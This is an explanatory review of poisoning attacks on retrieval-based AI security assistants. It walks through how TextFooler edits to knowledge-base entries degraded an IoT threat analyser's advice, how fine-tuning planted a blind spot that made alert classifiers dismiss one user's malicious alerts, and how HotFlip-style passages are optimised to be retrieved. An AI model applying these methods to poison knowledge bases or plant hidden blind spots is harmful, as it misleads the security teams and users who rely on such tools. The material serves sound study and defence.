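# Transferred data poisoning of retrieval-based AI security assistants

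## How security assistants use retrieved text, and how it can be poisoned

A retrieval-based security assistant is a language model that looks up text in a store of documents before it explains a security alert or recommends a fix. The general design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the store is the system's knowledge base. Demand for these assistants comes from the volume of alerts. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring software that raises thousands of alerts a day, of which human analysts examine only a small part. A language model without retrieval lacks information from after its training and from an organisation's private documents. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives both as reasons for retrieval, along with language models' tendency to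 state false facts with confidence.

Anyone who can change the documents a security assistant relies on may be able to change its advice. Poisoned text is text that an attacker places or alters in a knowledge base to make the system answer wrongly or badly. In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot inspect the target system designs the text on a different model and then uses it against the target.

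### From alert to advice

*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) describes an assistant built for networks of connected devices. Suppose someone tries one common password after another on the login page of a factory sensor. A conventional classifier, with no language model in it, reads statistics about the network traffic and labels it a password-guessing attack. The label triggers a lookup in the knowledge base, which returns a short description of how such attacks work and a specification of the device, covering its processor, memory, operating system and network interfaces. The software adds both texts to a prompt, and a language model writes an analysis of the attack and a set of countermeasures that the device can run.

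Poisoned text enters at the lookup. The classifier can label the attack correctly and the advice can still come out wrong.

Ikbarieh and colleagues describe two similar alert explainers. ShieldGPT adds domain knowledge to its prompts to explain floods of hostile traffic and propose defences, and ChatIDS puts the alerts of intrusion-detection software into plain language for people at home. Cadet and colleagues' system summarises the logs of a whole incident, retrieves the summaries closest to an investigator's question and writes a report, with remediation steps if the question calls for them. With its best model, the system found on average 94% of the facts sought across 17 malware scenarios. Without retrieval, the logs were too long for a model to take in, and the system missed all of the attackers' infrastructure.

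Threat-intelligence assistants start from published reports about hostile groups. *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (Prakash, Nour and colleagues, 2026) introduced AHLERT, which turns these reports into leads that an investigator can pursue on the organisation's own machines. Better retrieval, tied to a record of the organisation's assets, raised AHLERT's F1 score from 0.44 to 0.85. F1 combines the share of its leads that are correct with the share of all correct leads that it finds.

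A third family of assistants judges whether a known software flaw matters to a particular program. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security* takes a flaw's identifier and a packaged application, researches the flaw in public sources, inspects the application's files and issues a verdict such as "affected" or "not affected". NVIDIA advises that a security analyst vet all output. The task is hard even without an attacker. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 75 real cases, and the best reached an F1 score of 81.6% in deciding whether the program was affected. The right answer was "not affected" in 70.7% of the cases, so a false "not affected" would not look unusual to the person reading it.

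Some newer agents search live data instead of a prepared collection. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), each agent starts with a single alert and queries the organisation's log system for evidence before deciding whether to escalate.

### How the system chooses what to read

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meaning close together. The retriever converts the question into an embedding too, ranks the passages by their closeness to it, and returns the first *k*. This is called top-*k* retrieval. The simplest design tested in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) uses passages that run to 600 words and a *k* of eight, so a poisoned text must rank among the top eight passages to be retrieved.

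Two measures of closeness are common. The dot product multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both lists, so that only their direction counts:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, a question about the password-guessing alert has the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5.

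| Stored text | Embedding | Length | Dot product with question | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: description of password guessing | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| B: note on port scanning | (5, 0) | 5 | 15 | 0.60 |
| C: guide to traffic floods | (12, 5) | 13 | 56 | 0.86 |
| P: text planted by an attacker | (5, 12) | 13 | 63 | 0.97 |

With *k* set to two, cosine similarity and the dot product both select A and C when P is not in the store. Once P is added, both rank it first, which leaves room for only one other passage. Cosine similarity keeps A, the only genuine passage that answers the question. The dot product keeps C instead because it favours long embeddings, so the language model has no correct passage to compare with P.

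Dense retrievers compare embeddings, while sparse retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Sparse retrievers work well for exact strings, such as the identifier of a security flaw, but fail when the question and passage use different words for the same thing. Many systems use both. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) searched 8,651 security write-ups by both keyword and embedding, a combination they describe as common practice.

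Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and reorders the retriever's results. Jurafsky and Martin explain that joint reading is more accurate, because the model can relate every word of the question to every word of the passage, but takes too much computation to run over a whole collection. The reranker therefore scores only the passages the retriever selects. An attacker's passage must rank well with both models, and the reranker may score text quite differently from the retriever.

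The last component is the generator, the language model that writes the answer from the question and the remaining passages. In the basic design, the passages go into the prompt one after another, ahead of the question. Cadet and colleagues label each passage with the file it came from. Without such labels, the generator has no direct way to tell a vendor's notice from a stranger's blog post.

### Who can write to the knowledge base

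Security knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the first sources to publish it are often the least controlled. NVIDIA's agent reads the US National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's security advisories, the open-source database OSV.dev, vendors' own advisories and ordinary web pages. Park and colleagues add solutions to hacking competitions, repositories of demonstration exploits, issue threads and blogs. Anyone with an account can publish a repository or a write-up, whereas vendors control their own advisories. Each false write-up in Park and colleagues' study took 30 to 60 minutes to produce, and earlier research that they cite had already found fake and malicious code in public exploit repositories. The risk of retrieving poisoned text is highest just after a flaw becomes public, when outsiders' write-ups may be the only ones available.

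The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists an up-to-date knowledge base among a working assistant's needs. This requirement makes vetting harder, because a system that takes in new text within hours leaves people little time to check it.

Access to internal sources is narrower, though sometimes only slightly. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), an attacker can get in by editing a wiki page, uploading a document to a shared repository, or compromising a source that feeds the knowledge base. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) considers an adversary who can write to a store of just 60 policy rules, where a false rule has few competitors. An intruder adds to logs simply by being active on the network, but the entries record the intruder's actions and leave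 little room for free-form text.

An attacker needs different access to add an entry than to replace one. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as addition. The knowledge base $D$ becomes $D \cup D_{\text{poi}}$, where $D_{\text{poi}}$ is the set of poisoned documents, and the retriever and generator are unchanged. Publishing somewhere that the system collects from can be enough to add an entry. But the genuine entries remain, and the new text must outrank them. Even if it does, the generator may receive both versions and base its answer on the true one.

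Replacement swaps a genuine document $d$ for an altered version $d'$, giving $(D \setminus \{d\}) \cup \{d'\}$. The attacker now needs permission to edit existing entries, or control of their source, but the altered text faces much weaker competition for retrieval. In the example above, if the attacker overwrites text A, the new version only has to outrank notes on other subjects. Ikbarieh and colleagues replaced entries, while Park and colleagues added them but in some tests also withheld the correct write-ups on the same problem, which made those tests close to replacement. Success rates from either set-up are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed if the attacker could only add a page to a store full of good ones.

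### The two conditions

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out what a poisoned text must do, in terms that go back to PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack by Zou and colleagues. Under the retrieval condition, the text must be similar enough to the question to land in the top *k*. Under the generation condition, once it is in the prompt, it must mislead the generator into the wrong answer, against whatever the model learned in training. Since the text has no effect unless the system retrieves it, the two combine by multiplication:

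$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The hit rate is the share of questions for which a poisoned text appears among the top *k* retrieved texts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, which varies from study to study. If the goal is to change the answer, and a poisoned text reaches the prompt in 90% of attempts and changes the answer in 30% of those, the attack success rate is 27%. Arzanipour and colleagues count an attack as successful as soon as the system retrieves a poisoned document, whatever the generator then writes, so by their definition the same attack succeeds 90% of the time. Retrieved texts do fail to change answers in practice. Park and colleagues saw agents retrieve a false write-up and then reject it because program code they could see contradicted it.

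### Poisoned documents and poisoned training

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning attacks in the older sense, as attacks on the training stage in which an adversary inserts or modifies the examples a model learns from. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, carried out such an attack on a security tool. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to label alerts as malicious or benign. The clean data held 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 of them benign. For the poisoned version they added 100 malicious alerts from a user named Alice, all labelled benign.

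| State of the model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts (Llama / Qwen) | Alice's malicious alerts labelled benign (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% / 17.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% / 86% | 20% / 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% / 82.7% | 100% / 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed all of Alice's malicious alerts. On ordinary alerts, they scored more than four times as high as the models a security team would have started with, so the team could easily mistake them for an upgrade.

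As the middle row shows, clean Qwen already dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts, so the poison accounts for 29 percentage points there, against 80 for Llama. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because a model that labelled everything benign would score about 85% on data with this mix, slightly more than the poisoned models did. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate figure for malicious alerts from other users, so the experiment does not establish that the blind spot was confined to Alice. They acknowledge that their alerts were synthetic and identical in structure, and that real logs are far messier.

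Poison of this kind is in the model's weights, so it is present for every alert, and removing it means retraining or replacing the model. Poisoned text in a knowledge base does not change the weights and has an effect only when the system retrieves it. If someone finds and deletes the entry, it can no longer affect later lookups.

### Surrogates and transfer

How an attacker designs poisoned text depends on what the attacker can inspect. In NIST's terms, a white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to send questions and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. A single label can mislead for a RAG system because it contains several models, and a study may assume that the attacker has full access to the retriever but none to the generator.

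A surrogate model is a stand-in for the target that the attacker can inspect. The attacker develops the poisoned text with white-box access to the surrogate, then tries it on the real system. NIST reports that these attacks often transfer because different models learn partly overlapping decision boundaries, which separate one kind of input from another. It cites research that attributes their success mainly to the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

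Transfer in this sense is different from transfer learning, which means adapting an already trained model to a new task with a small amount of new data. Ikbarieh and colleagues call their attack "transfer-learning-based", and it involves both. Their surrogate was BERT, an older language model trained on general text, and they used transfer learning to adapt it to sort descriptions of cyberattacks by type. They then took descriptions altered to fool BERT and used them against an assistant running ChatGPT-5 Thinking. The attack transfers if those descriptions also degrade the assistant's advice.

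An attacker can use a surrogate model without adapting it, by training one from scratch or using a published one unchanged, and even a carefully adapted surrogate can produce text that has no effect on the target. Ikbarieh and colleagues argue that adapting BERT approximates the decision boundary of the black-box target. But their BERT model sorts descriptions into classes, while the assistant ranks passages with one model and writes advice with another, so a change that flips BERT's label need not alter the ranking or the advice.

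## A test on an Internet-of-Things threat analyser

In November 2025 Ikbarieh and colleagues tried their attack on an assistant that two of them had helped to design. They altered the attack descriptions in its knowledge base, gave it the same network traffic before and after the change, and scored both sets of answers out of ten. The average score fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the traffic and the scorer. This is reasonable evidence that the altered entries made the advice worse, but much weaker evidence of transfer, because the study has no comparison that separates the effect of fooling BERT from that of giving the assistant a badly worded description.

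### The assistant

The assistant comes from *LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks* (Ikbarieh, Gupta and Mahalal, 2025), a paper from the previous month. The Internet of Things consists of sensors, cameras, industrial controllers and household gadgets that connect to networks. Many of these devices have little memory or processing power, which limits the defences they can run.

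The traffic classifier is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on how to label each traffic record. For the framework paper, Ikbarieh and colleagues trained it on two public datasets of recorded traffic. Edge-IIoTset comes from a test network of small computers, industrial controllers and routers, and CICIoT2023 from a mock smart home with 105 devices. They kept the 13 attack types that appear in both. CICIoT2023 divides some of these more finely, so it has 15 attack classes and Edge-IIoTset has 13, for a total of 28 scenarios. The random forest beat eight other models, with F1 scores of 0.93 on Edge-IIoTset and 0.81 on CICIoT2023.

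The classifier did worst on rare attacks. On the CICIoT2023 dataset, it correctly labelled only 20% of malicious file uploads and 41% of SQL injections, which insert commands into a database query. When the label is wrong, the assistant retrieves an accurate description of the wrong attack, so it can receive misleading text even if nobody has tampered with the knowledge base. The poisoning test did not measure this error because each prompt named the correct attack.

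The attack descriptions in the knowledge base come from research papers and official guidance. The embedding model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is small and open. The search library FAISS finds the entry closest to the detected label, and a separate index does the same for the device's name. The retriever's query is therefore a phrase of two or three words, such as "port scanning", and never an analyst's own wording. A fixed table of labels could have been used instead, but the system uses embeddings because the two collections sometimes give the same attack different names.

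The prompt contains the retrieved description, the device's specification, the name of the attack and the traffic record, with an instruction to write configuration code with the countermeasures. In the framework paper, ChatGPT-o3 wrote better answers than DeepSeek-R1, and the poisoning test used o3's successor, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, then one of the strongest models available. The test altered only the description and kept the other three inputs accurate, which gave the model a good chance of noticing or ignoring a poor description.

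### The surrogate and the altered entries

Ikbarieh and colleagues needed many labelled examples to adapt BERT as a surrogate, but the knowledge base has only 18 attack descriptions because some of the 28 scenarios share one. They had ChatGPT-5 Instant, a faster model from the same family as the target, write 30 paraphrases of each description, keeping the technical content but leaving out the names of attacks and protocols. They fine-tuned BERT on 432 of the 540 paraphrases and tested it on the other 108, six for each attack.

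BERT named the attack correctly for 105 of the 108 texts, or 97.22%. In each of its three errors, it mistook one of three closely related floods of TCP traffic for another. TCP is the protocol that sets up most internet connections.

This was an easy test because every text in it was a paraphrase of a passage that BERT had already seen in 24 other wordings. The score shows that BERT could recognise those 18 passages in new words, but not whether it would recognise an unrelated writer's description of port scanning. The attack did not depend on that ability, because the passages to alter were the same 18.

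The attacker in this set-up must know the labels and text of the knowledge-base entries to build the surrogate, and must be able to overwrite those entries to plant the results. Only the language model is a black box. Someone with that much control could do much cruder damage, so the main advantage of small edits is that a person checking the entries might miss them.

The edits were made with TextFooler, a method that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* to test classifiers. It finds the words that matter most to a classifier's decision and swaps them for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, while checking grammar and meaning. It cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. BERT was then among the strongest models for classifying text. The attack succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label,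 a measure that suited that kind of task.

Ikbarieh and colleagues used TextFooler to alter the 18 original descriptions so that their fine-tuned BERT assigned each one to the wrong attack. They then replaced the originals in the knowledge base with the altered descriptions.

### The scores

The scoring scheme also came from the framework paper. It has ten criteria worth one point each: three on identifying and explaining the attack, three on the quality and practicality of the countermeasures, two on technical depth, and two on clarity and sound reasoning. For every scenario, ChatGPT-5 Thinking wrote one answer from the original description and one from the altered description. Eight judge models (language models that score another model's answers) marked each pair. Each came from a different developer, and they included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also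 marked the answers.

The last column of the table gives the scores that DeepSeek-R1 had earned in the framework paper with nothing altered.

| Traffic | Scored by | ChatGPT-5 Thinking, original entries | ChatGPT-5 Thinking, altered entries | Fall | DeepSeek-R1, original entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Judge models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 | 8.19 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Authors | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 | 8.85 |
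| CICIoT2023 | Judge models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 | 8.05 |
| CICIoT2023 | Authors | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 | 8.53 |

The authors marked the poisoned assistant slightly below DeepSeek-R1 with clean entries, but the judge models still marked it clearly higher. The comparison is rough, because several of the judge models had changed between the two papers and each answer was marked alongside a different rival. But it gives some idea of the size of the effect. Going by the authors' marks, which were less favourable to the assistant, the attack lowered the quality of its answers about as much as choosing the weaker of two good models would have.

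Ikbarieh and colleagues describe the degradation as "measurable, albeit limited". Every judge model gave the altered answers a lower average score than the originals on both collections. On Edge-IIoTset, Falcon H1 34B gave the original answers a perfect average of 10 and the altered ones 8.23, a fall of 1.77. If the published average is a simple mean over the eight judges, the average fall across the other seven was only about 0.46.

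The fall was larger on CICIoT2023, and the paper does not explain why. The reason may be that the two collections record traffic differently. Edge-IIoTset records include readable content, such as the username and password submitted to a login page, from which a capable model can often recognise an attack unaided. CICIoT2023 records are mostly statistics, such as packet sizes and counts of control signals, so the model may have relied more on the description. If so, this kind of poisoning would do most harm where the rest of the evidence is hardest to read. The difference in the fall is small, though, and is based on 13 scenarios from one collection and 15 from the other.

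### The port-scanning case

The paper presents only one scenario from start to finish, a port scan from CICIoT2023. A port is a numbered channel through which a device offers a service, such as a web page or a remote login. A port scan sends probes to many ports to see which ones respond. The description of this attack needed only five word substitutions, the fewest of any description, before BERT classified it as vulnerability scanning, which is a search for known weaknesses. The altered text had a cosine similarity of 0.7631 to the original.

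Given the original description, ChatGPT-5 Thinking firmly linked the traffic to a port scan, citing the high packet rate, the lack of return traffic, the many TCP control flags and the absence of completed connections. Given the altered description, it cited the same signs and still described an automated sweep across many ports. It then began to discuss exposed interfaces, a shift that Ikbarieh and colleagues attribute to the altered wording. An interface is a device's connection to a network, so the term is wrong here, but a security analyst would probably still understand from the answer that someone was scanning the device.

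The countermeasures lost some detail too. Both answers recommended firewall rules and intrusion prevention suited to the device, a small, cheap computer called a Raspberry Pi 4. Only the answer based on the original description also recommended a dedicated tool for detecting port scans. The other answer also lacked complete configuration code for two of its suggestions, dividing the network into segments and automatically blocking offending addresses, so an administrator would have had more to work out alone.

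The authors gave the first answer 10 and the second 8, and ChatGPT-5 Instant, as the judge model, gave them 10 and 8.5. The authors found both answers well organised, technically sound and free of invented facts. The poisoned answer did not tell anyone to ignore the scan, switch off a defence or run something harmful, and an operator who followed it would still have put sensible protections in place.

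This case involved the smallest edit in the set, and others may have gone worse. The paper gives only averages for the rest, which hide the worst cases. A mean fall of 1.24 points over 15 scenarios could come from every answer losing about a point, or from three answers losing about six points each while the others held steady, which would worry a security team much more.

### A lookup without competition

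Because the originals had been removed, the altered entries competed only with entries about other attacks, and the retriever searched by the attack's name. Ikbarieh and colleagues say that the assistant retrieves the altered entries in place of the originals, but they report no hit rate. Of the two conditions for poisoning, the design makes retrieval very likely and tests only the effect on the answer.

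*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, a later paper from an overlapping group, did measure retrieval. One false rule added to a store of 60 genuine ones reached the top three results for 17 of 20 commands, but the attacker knew which embedding model the system used. Nobody checked how the device-security assistant's embedding model would rank text designed using BERT against a genuine entry on the same attack.

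TextFooler changed each description until BERT classified it as a different attack. If the assistant's embedding model shared BERT's mistakes, a search for "port scanning" could have returned the entry for another attack, giving the language model the wrong description. Otherwise, the search would have returned the intended entry with its altered wording. Either failure could lower the score, but they need different remedies. In the published case, the assistant received the intended entry. A log of the entry retrieved for each of the 28 scenarios would have shown which failure occurred in the others, and would also have provided a direct measure of transfer from BERT to the retriever.

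### Doubts about the marking

The judge models saw the two answers side by side, with the pre-attack answer first in the published template. The paper does not mention repeating the test with the order reversed, which matters because some judge models favour the answer shown first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task, with the order of the answers randomised. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the answer shown first won most of the trials in 21 of the 29 tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini it did so in 17, which could be chance.

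The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that this bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. The answers in the poisoning study were close, with both sets averaging well above 8. That study used different judge models from the two that Yagubyan tested, so the size of any such bias is unknown, but it would always push towards the reported result.

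Ordinary inconsistency in the judge models is less of a threat. Yagubyan found that, on average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict on that pair, and recommends repeating each comparison. Such noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it should partly cancel out over 28 scenarios. It still makes the exact size of the fall uncertain, and Ikbarieh and colleagues report no repeated runs, measure of spread or significance test. Using eight judge models does not make up for this, because they all marked the same 28 pairs of answers.

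The judge models were also given the original description. This was meant to keep the altered text from misleading them too, which is a sensible precaution. But one answer in each pair had been written from that same description, and could share its vocabulary and emphasis. An equally good answer in different terms might have lost marks for seeming less closely matched to the attack. ChatGPT-5 Instant's criticism of the port-scanning answer was partly of this kind, since it found a weaker link between the traffic and the described behaviour.

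The researchers' own marks are more clearly open to bias, because they had designed the attack and knew what result would count as success. They do not say whether they marked the answers blind, how many of them marked each answer, or how well they agreed. Their marks fell further than the judge models' on both collections, by 1.04 points against 0.62 on one and 1.24 against 1.07 on the other. Their security expertise may have helped them notice losses that the models missed, or they may equally have found losses because they expected them. Independent experts who did not know the purpose of the test could have helped distinguish these explanations.

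### Whether BERT's mistakes carried over

The attack transferred only if whatever made BERT misread a description also made that description harder for ChatGPT-5 Thinking to use. The fall alone does not show this, even if all of it is real.

Earlier work gives mixed grounds for expecting this, because how far an alteration transfers from one model to another appears to depend on the task. When Jin and colleagues altered film reviews to fool BERT and gave them to two other classifiers, accuracy fell only slightly, from about 90% on unaltered reviews to 84% and 85%. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of two other models fell much further, from 84% to 58% and from 87% to 55%.

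*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether texts altered to fool small classifiers also mislead language models. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 sorted news stories by topic and reviews by sentiment. When TextFooler altered the texts to fool a group of small classifiers, the language models mislabelled 9% to 17% of those they had previously labelled correctly. The paper's own newer method raised this to between 32% and 73%. Alterations designed on small classifiers can therefore mislead much larger models, but TextFooler, the method used against the assistant, seldom did so. All three language models were also far weaker than ChatGPT-5 Thinking.

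The language models in these experiments also had a harder task in one respect, because they had to find the right label from the altered text alone, whereas ChatGPT-5 Thinking had the right label in its prompt. Ikbarieh and colleagues wanted to confuse its context with descriptions of the wrong attack. In the port-scanning case, BERT classified the altered text as vulnerability scanning, but ChatGPT-5 Thinking still described a port scan. It did use some of the altered vocabulary, but a model that draws on a passage in its prompt tends to do that whether or not BERT misclassifies the passage.

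### Poisoned text or poor text

The simplest alternative explanation is that the altered entries were worse descriptions for any reader, which made the advice slightly worse. If so, the surrogate only supplied bad edits.

Ikbarieh and colleagues call their edits meaning-preserving, but TextFooler has a poor record of preserving meaning. Jin and colleagues asked people whether altered film reviews were similar to the originals, and the answers averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected that two passages can seem similar because they differ in only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 out of 5, where 4 meant "agree". When they tightened TextFooler's rules to match human judgement,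 its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were harsher in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people rate individual word swaps from four attack methods, then used the ratings to estimate how many successful attacks consisted entirely of acceptable swaps. The estimate was about 4% for TextFooler and lower for the other methods. They conclude that the success of such attacks is "mainly based on feeding poor data to the model". Their estimate makes the simplifying assumption that swaps are independent of each other, and both critiques used news stories and reviews rather than technical text.

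An odd synonym probably does more harm in technical text than in a film review, because terms in network security have exact meanings. The confusion of ports with interfaces shows how a near-synonym in everyday English can be a factual error in a description of an attack. The similarity figure of 0.7631 also suggests that the changes affected the meaning, although Ikbarieh and colleagues do not name the embedding model behind it, and figures from different models are not strictly comparable. As a rough comparison, Hauser and colleagues note that Morris's group had to require a sentence similarity of 0.98 before people agreed, on average, that the meaning had been preserved. The port-scanning description needed the fewest changes.

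A fair test of the surrogate's contribution would compare two sets of edits of equal size, one that fools BERT and one that does not. The poisoning study has no such comparison, although Jin and colleagues had made one when they introduced TextFooler. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3% when they swapped words chosen at random, and to 11.5% when TextFooler chose the same share of words. The poisoning study reports only the combined effect on the assistant of swapping words and choosing them to fool BERT. If random swaps had produced the same fall of about a point, building and fooling a surrogate would have gained the attacker nothing.

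It would also help to know how much the descriptions improved the assistant's answers before any tampering. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used the same embedding model and search library as the assistant, with a small version of Llama 3.1 as the generator, and altered passages after retrieval. The questions were about well-known facts. With one of three passages altered, the model went wrong on 35.7% of the questions it had answered correctly from clean text, and with all three altered, on 72.0%. But the model was right 83.7% of the time when it answered from memory, without any passages, and 77.6% of the time with clean passages, so retrieval was making its answers slightly worse even before the tampering.

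The large effect of tampering came from an instruction to answer only from the passages. When given true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer every time, although it could answer many of the questions without any passages. The device-security assistant had no comparable restriction. It was given the traffic record and the name of the attack, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking would have been able to explain what a port scan is without a description. This may be why altering the descriptions reduced its performance so little.

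An error in an earlier version of Fasolino's study also shows why baselines need checking. Because of a programming mistake, the condition labelled as free of tampering always contained one altered passage, and the resulting gap looked like random variation between runs. In the corrected version, two runs on identical text gave 115 and 114 correct answers out of 147, so chance made almost no difference. A similar check on ChatGPT-5 Thinking, with two answers from the same original description graded as if one of them had been poisoned, would have shown how much of the fall came from the grading procedure.

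Running the 28 scenarios again with no attack description would have been just as informative. If the authors had given those answers an average score of about 8.7 on Edge-IIoTset, the same as with the altered entries, the poisoning would have done no more harm than deleting the descriptions. A clearly higher average would have meant that the altered text was misleading the model.

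## Why poisoned text built for one retriever often fails on another

The device-security test did not show whether text designed on one model would affect a different retriever. Other researchers have measured this directly and found that text built with the best-known method almost never does. Earlier attacks on classifiers transferred between models much more readily.

### Attacks that carry between classifiers

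*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described barely visible changes to an image that could make a neural network misclassify it. Networks with a different number of layers, and networks trained on a separate set of images, also misclassified many of the altered images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed both effects mainly to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

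Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the finding to other kinds of classifier. They altered images of handwritten digits to fool one kind and tested them on the rest. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the images, depending on which classifier the images were altered to fool, while a neural network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%. In a separate test, they sent 800 queries each to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a surrogate on the answers, and used it to make Amazon's classifier misclassify 96% of inputs and Google's 89%. They expected such transfer between models that perform the same task.

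Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explained why the rates vary so much. They studied evasion attacks, which alter an input to a finished model, and the poisoning of training data. A model's loss measures how wrong it is on an input, and the gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For a small alteration of size $\varepsilon$, designed on a surrogate, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

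$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \times |g_{\text{target}}| \times \cos\theta$$

where $|g_{\text{target}}|$ is the size of the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. A large gradient means that the target is sensitive to small changes, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine measures how far the two models agree about which changes do harm. If it is 1, the attack works as well as one designed on the target itself. If it is 0.3, the attack has 30% of that effect, and if it is 0, none.

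A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies when someone retrains it on a different sample of data. If it varies a lot, the weak point the attacker finds may be specific to that surrogate. In the evasion tests, on handwritten digits and Android malware, simpler surrogates with more stable losses worked better on average. For poisoned training data, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target.

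Knowledge-base poisoning doesn't change the weights, so despite its name it resembles evasion more than poisoned training. But the formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes a small change to the input, and the passages in the next experiment looked little like ordinary text.

### Passages built to match many questions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wanted a few planted passages to appear in the results for a wide range of questions. They looked for the passage $a$ with the highest average similarity to a set of sample questions $Q$:

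$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q) \cdot E_p(a)$$

Here $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the parts of the retriever that convert questions and passages into embeddings, and the dot product measures their similarity. The search adapts HotFlip, an earlier method for attacking text classifiers. It starts from an ordinary passage and repeatedly replaces one word or word fragment with another that raises the average similarity, using the retriever's gradients to find good candidates. To make several passages, the researchers grouped similar sample questions and built one passage for each group.

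The resulting passages were strings of unrelated words that a perplexity filter could easily detect. They also contained no false claims, because the method was designed only to get them retrieved. When Zhong and colleagues put a fixed false message at the start of the text, ten passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions, compared with 98.1% without the message.

Those figures are for Contriever, an openly published dense retriever, searching about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Zhong and colleagues call them attack success rates, but they are hit rates, since no language model wrote an answer. With 50 poisoned passages, the hit rate was 99.4%. Other retrievers were harder to attack. For DPR, an older retriever trained on pairs of questions and passages, 50 poisoned passages had a hit rate of only 18.8%, although 500 raised it to at least 50%.

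### Three meanings of transfer

The researchers had not used any of the questions in these tests to build the passages. Papers often use "transfer" or "generalisation" to describe success on new questions like these, on a new subject, or on a new retriever. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who cannot inspect the target, because only success on a new retriever involves a model other than the one used to design the passages.

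| What changes after the design | What stays the same | Hit rate reported by Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Retriever and document collection | 99.4% on Contriever |
| The subject area, with new questions and documents | Retriever | On Contriever, 94.1% for finance, 76.1% for scientific papers, 69.6% for arguments |
| The retriever | Document collection and type of question | Below 0.5% between similar models, none across model families, 0% on BM25 |

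Contriever and a version of it trained further on web-search questions are an example of similar models. BM25 is a standard sparse, or word-matching, retriever. Zhong and colleagues also tried attacking BM25 directly, but their search produced passages that repeated a single word, and BM25 retrieved none of them.

A paper can report strong transfer without testing the same poisoned text on a second retriever. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, for example, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) use "transfer" to mean moving passages to new subjects. They attacked five retrievers but designed a separate passage for each.

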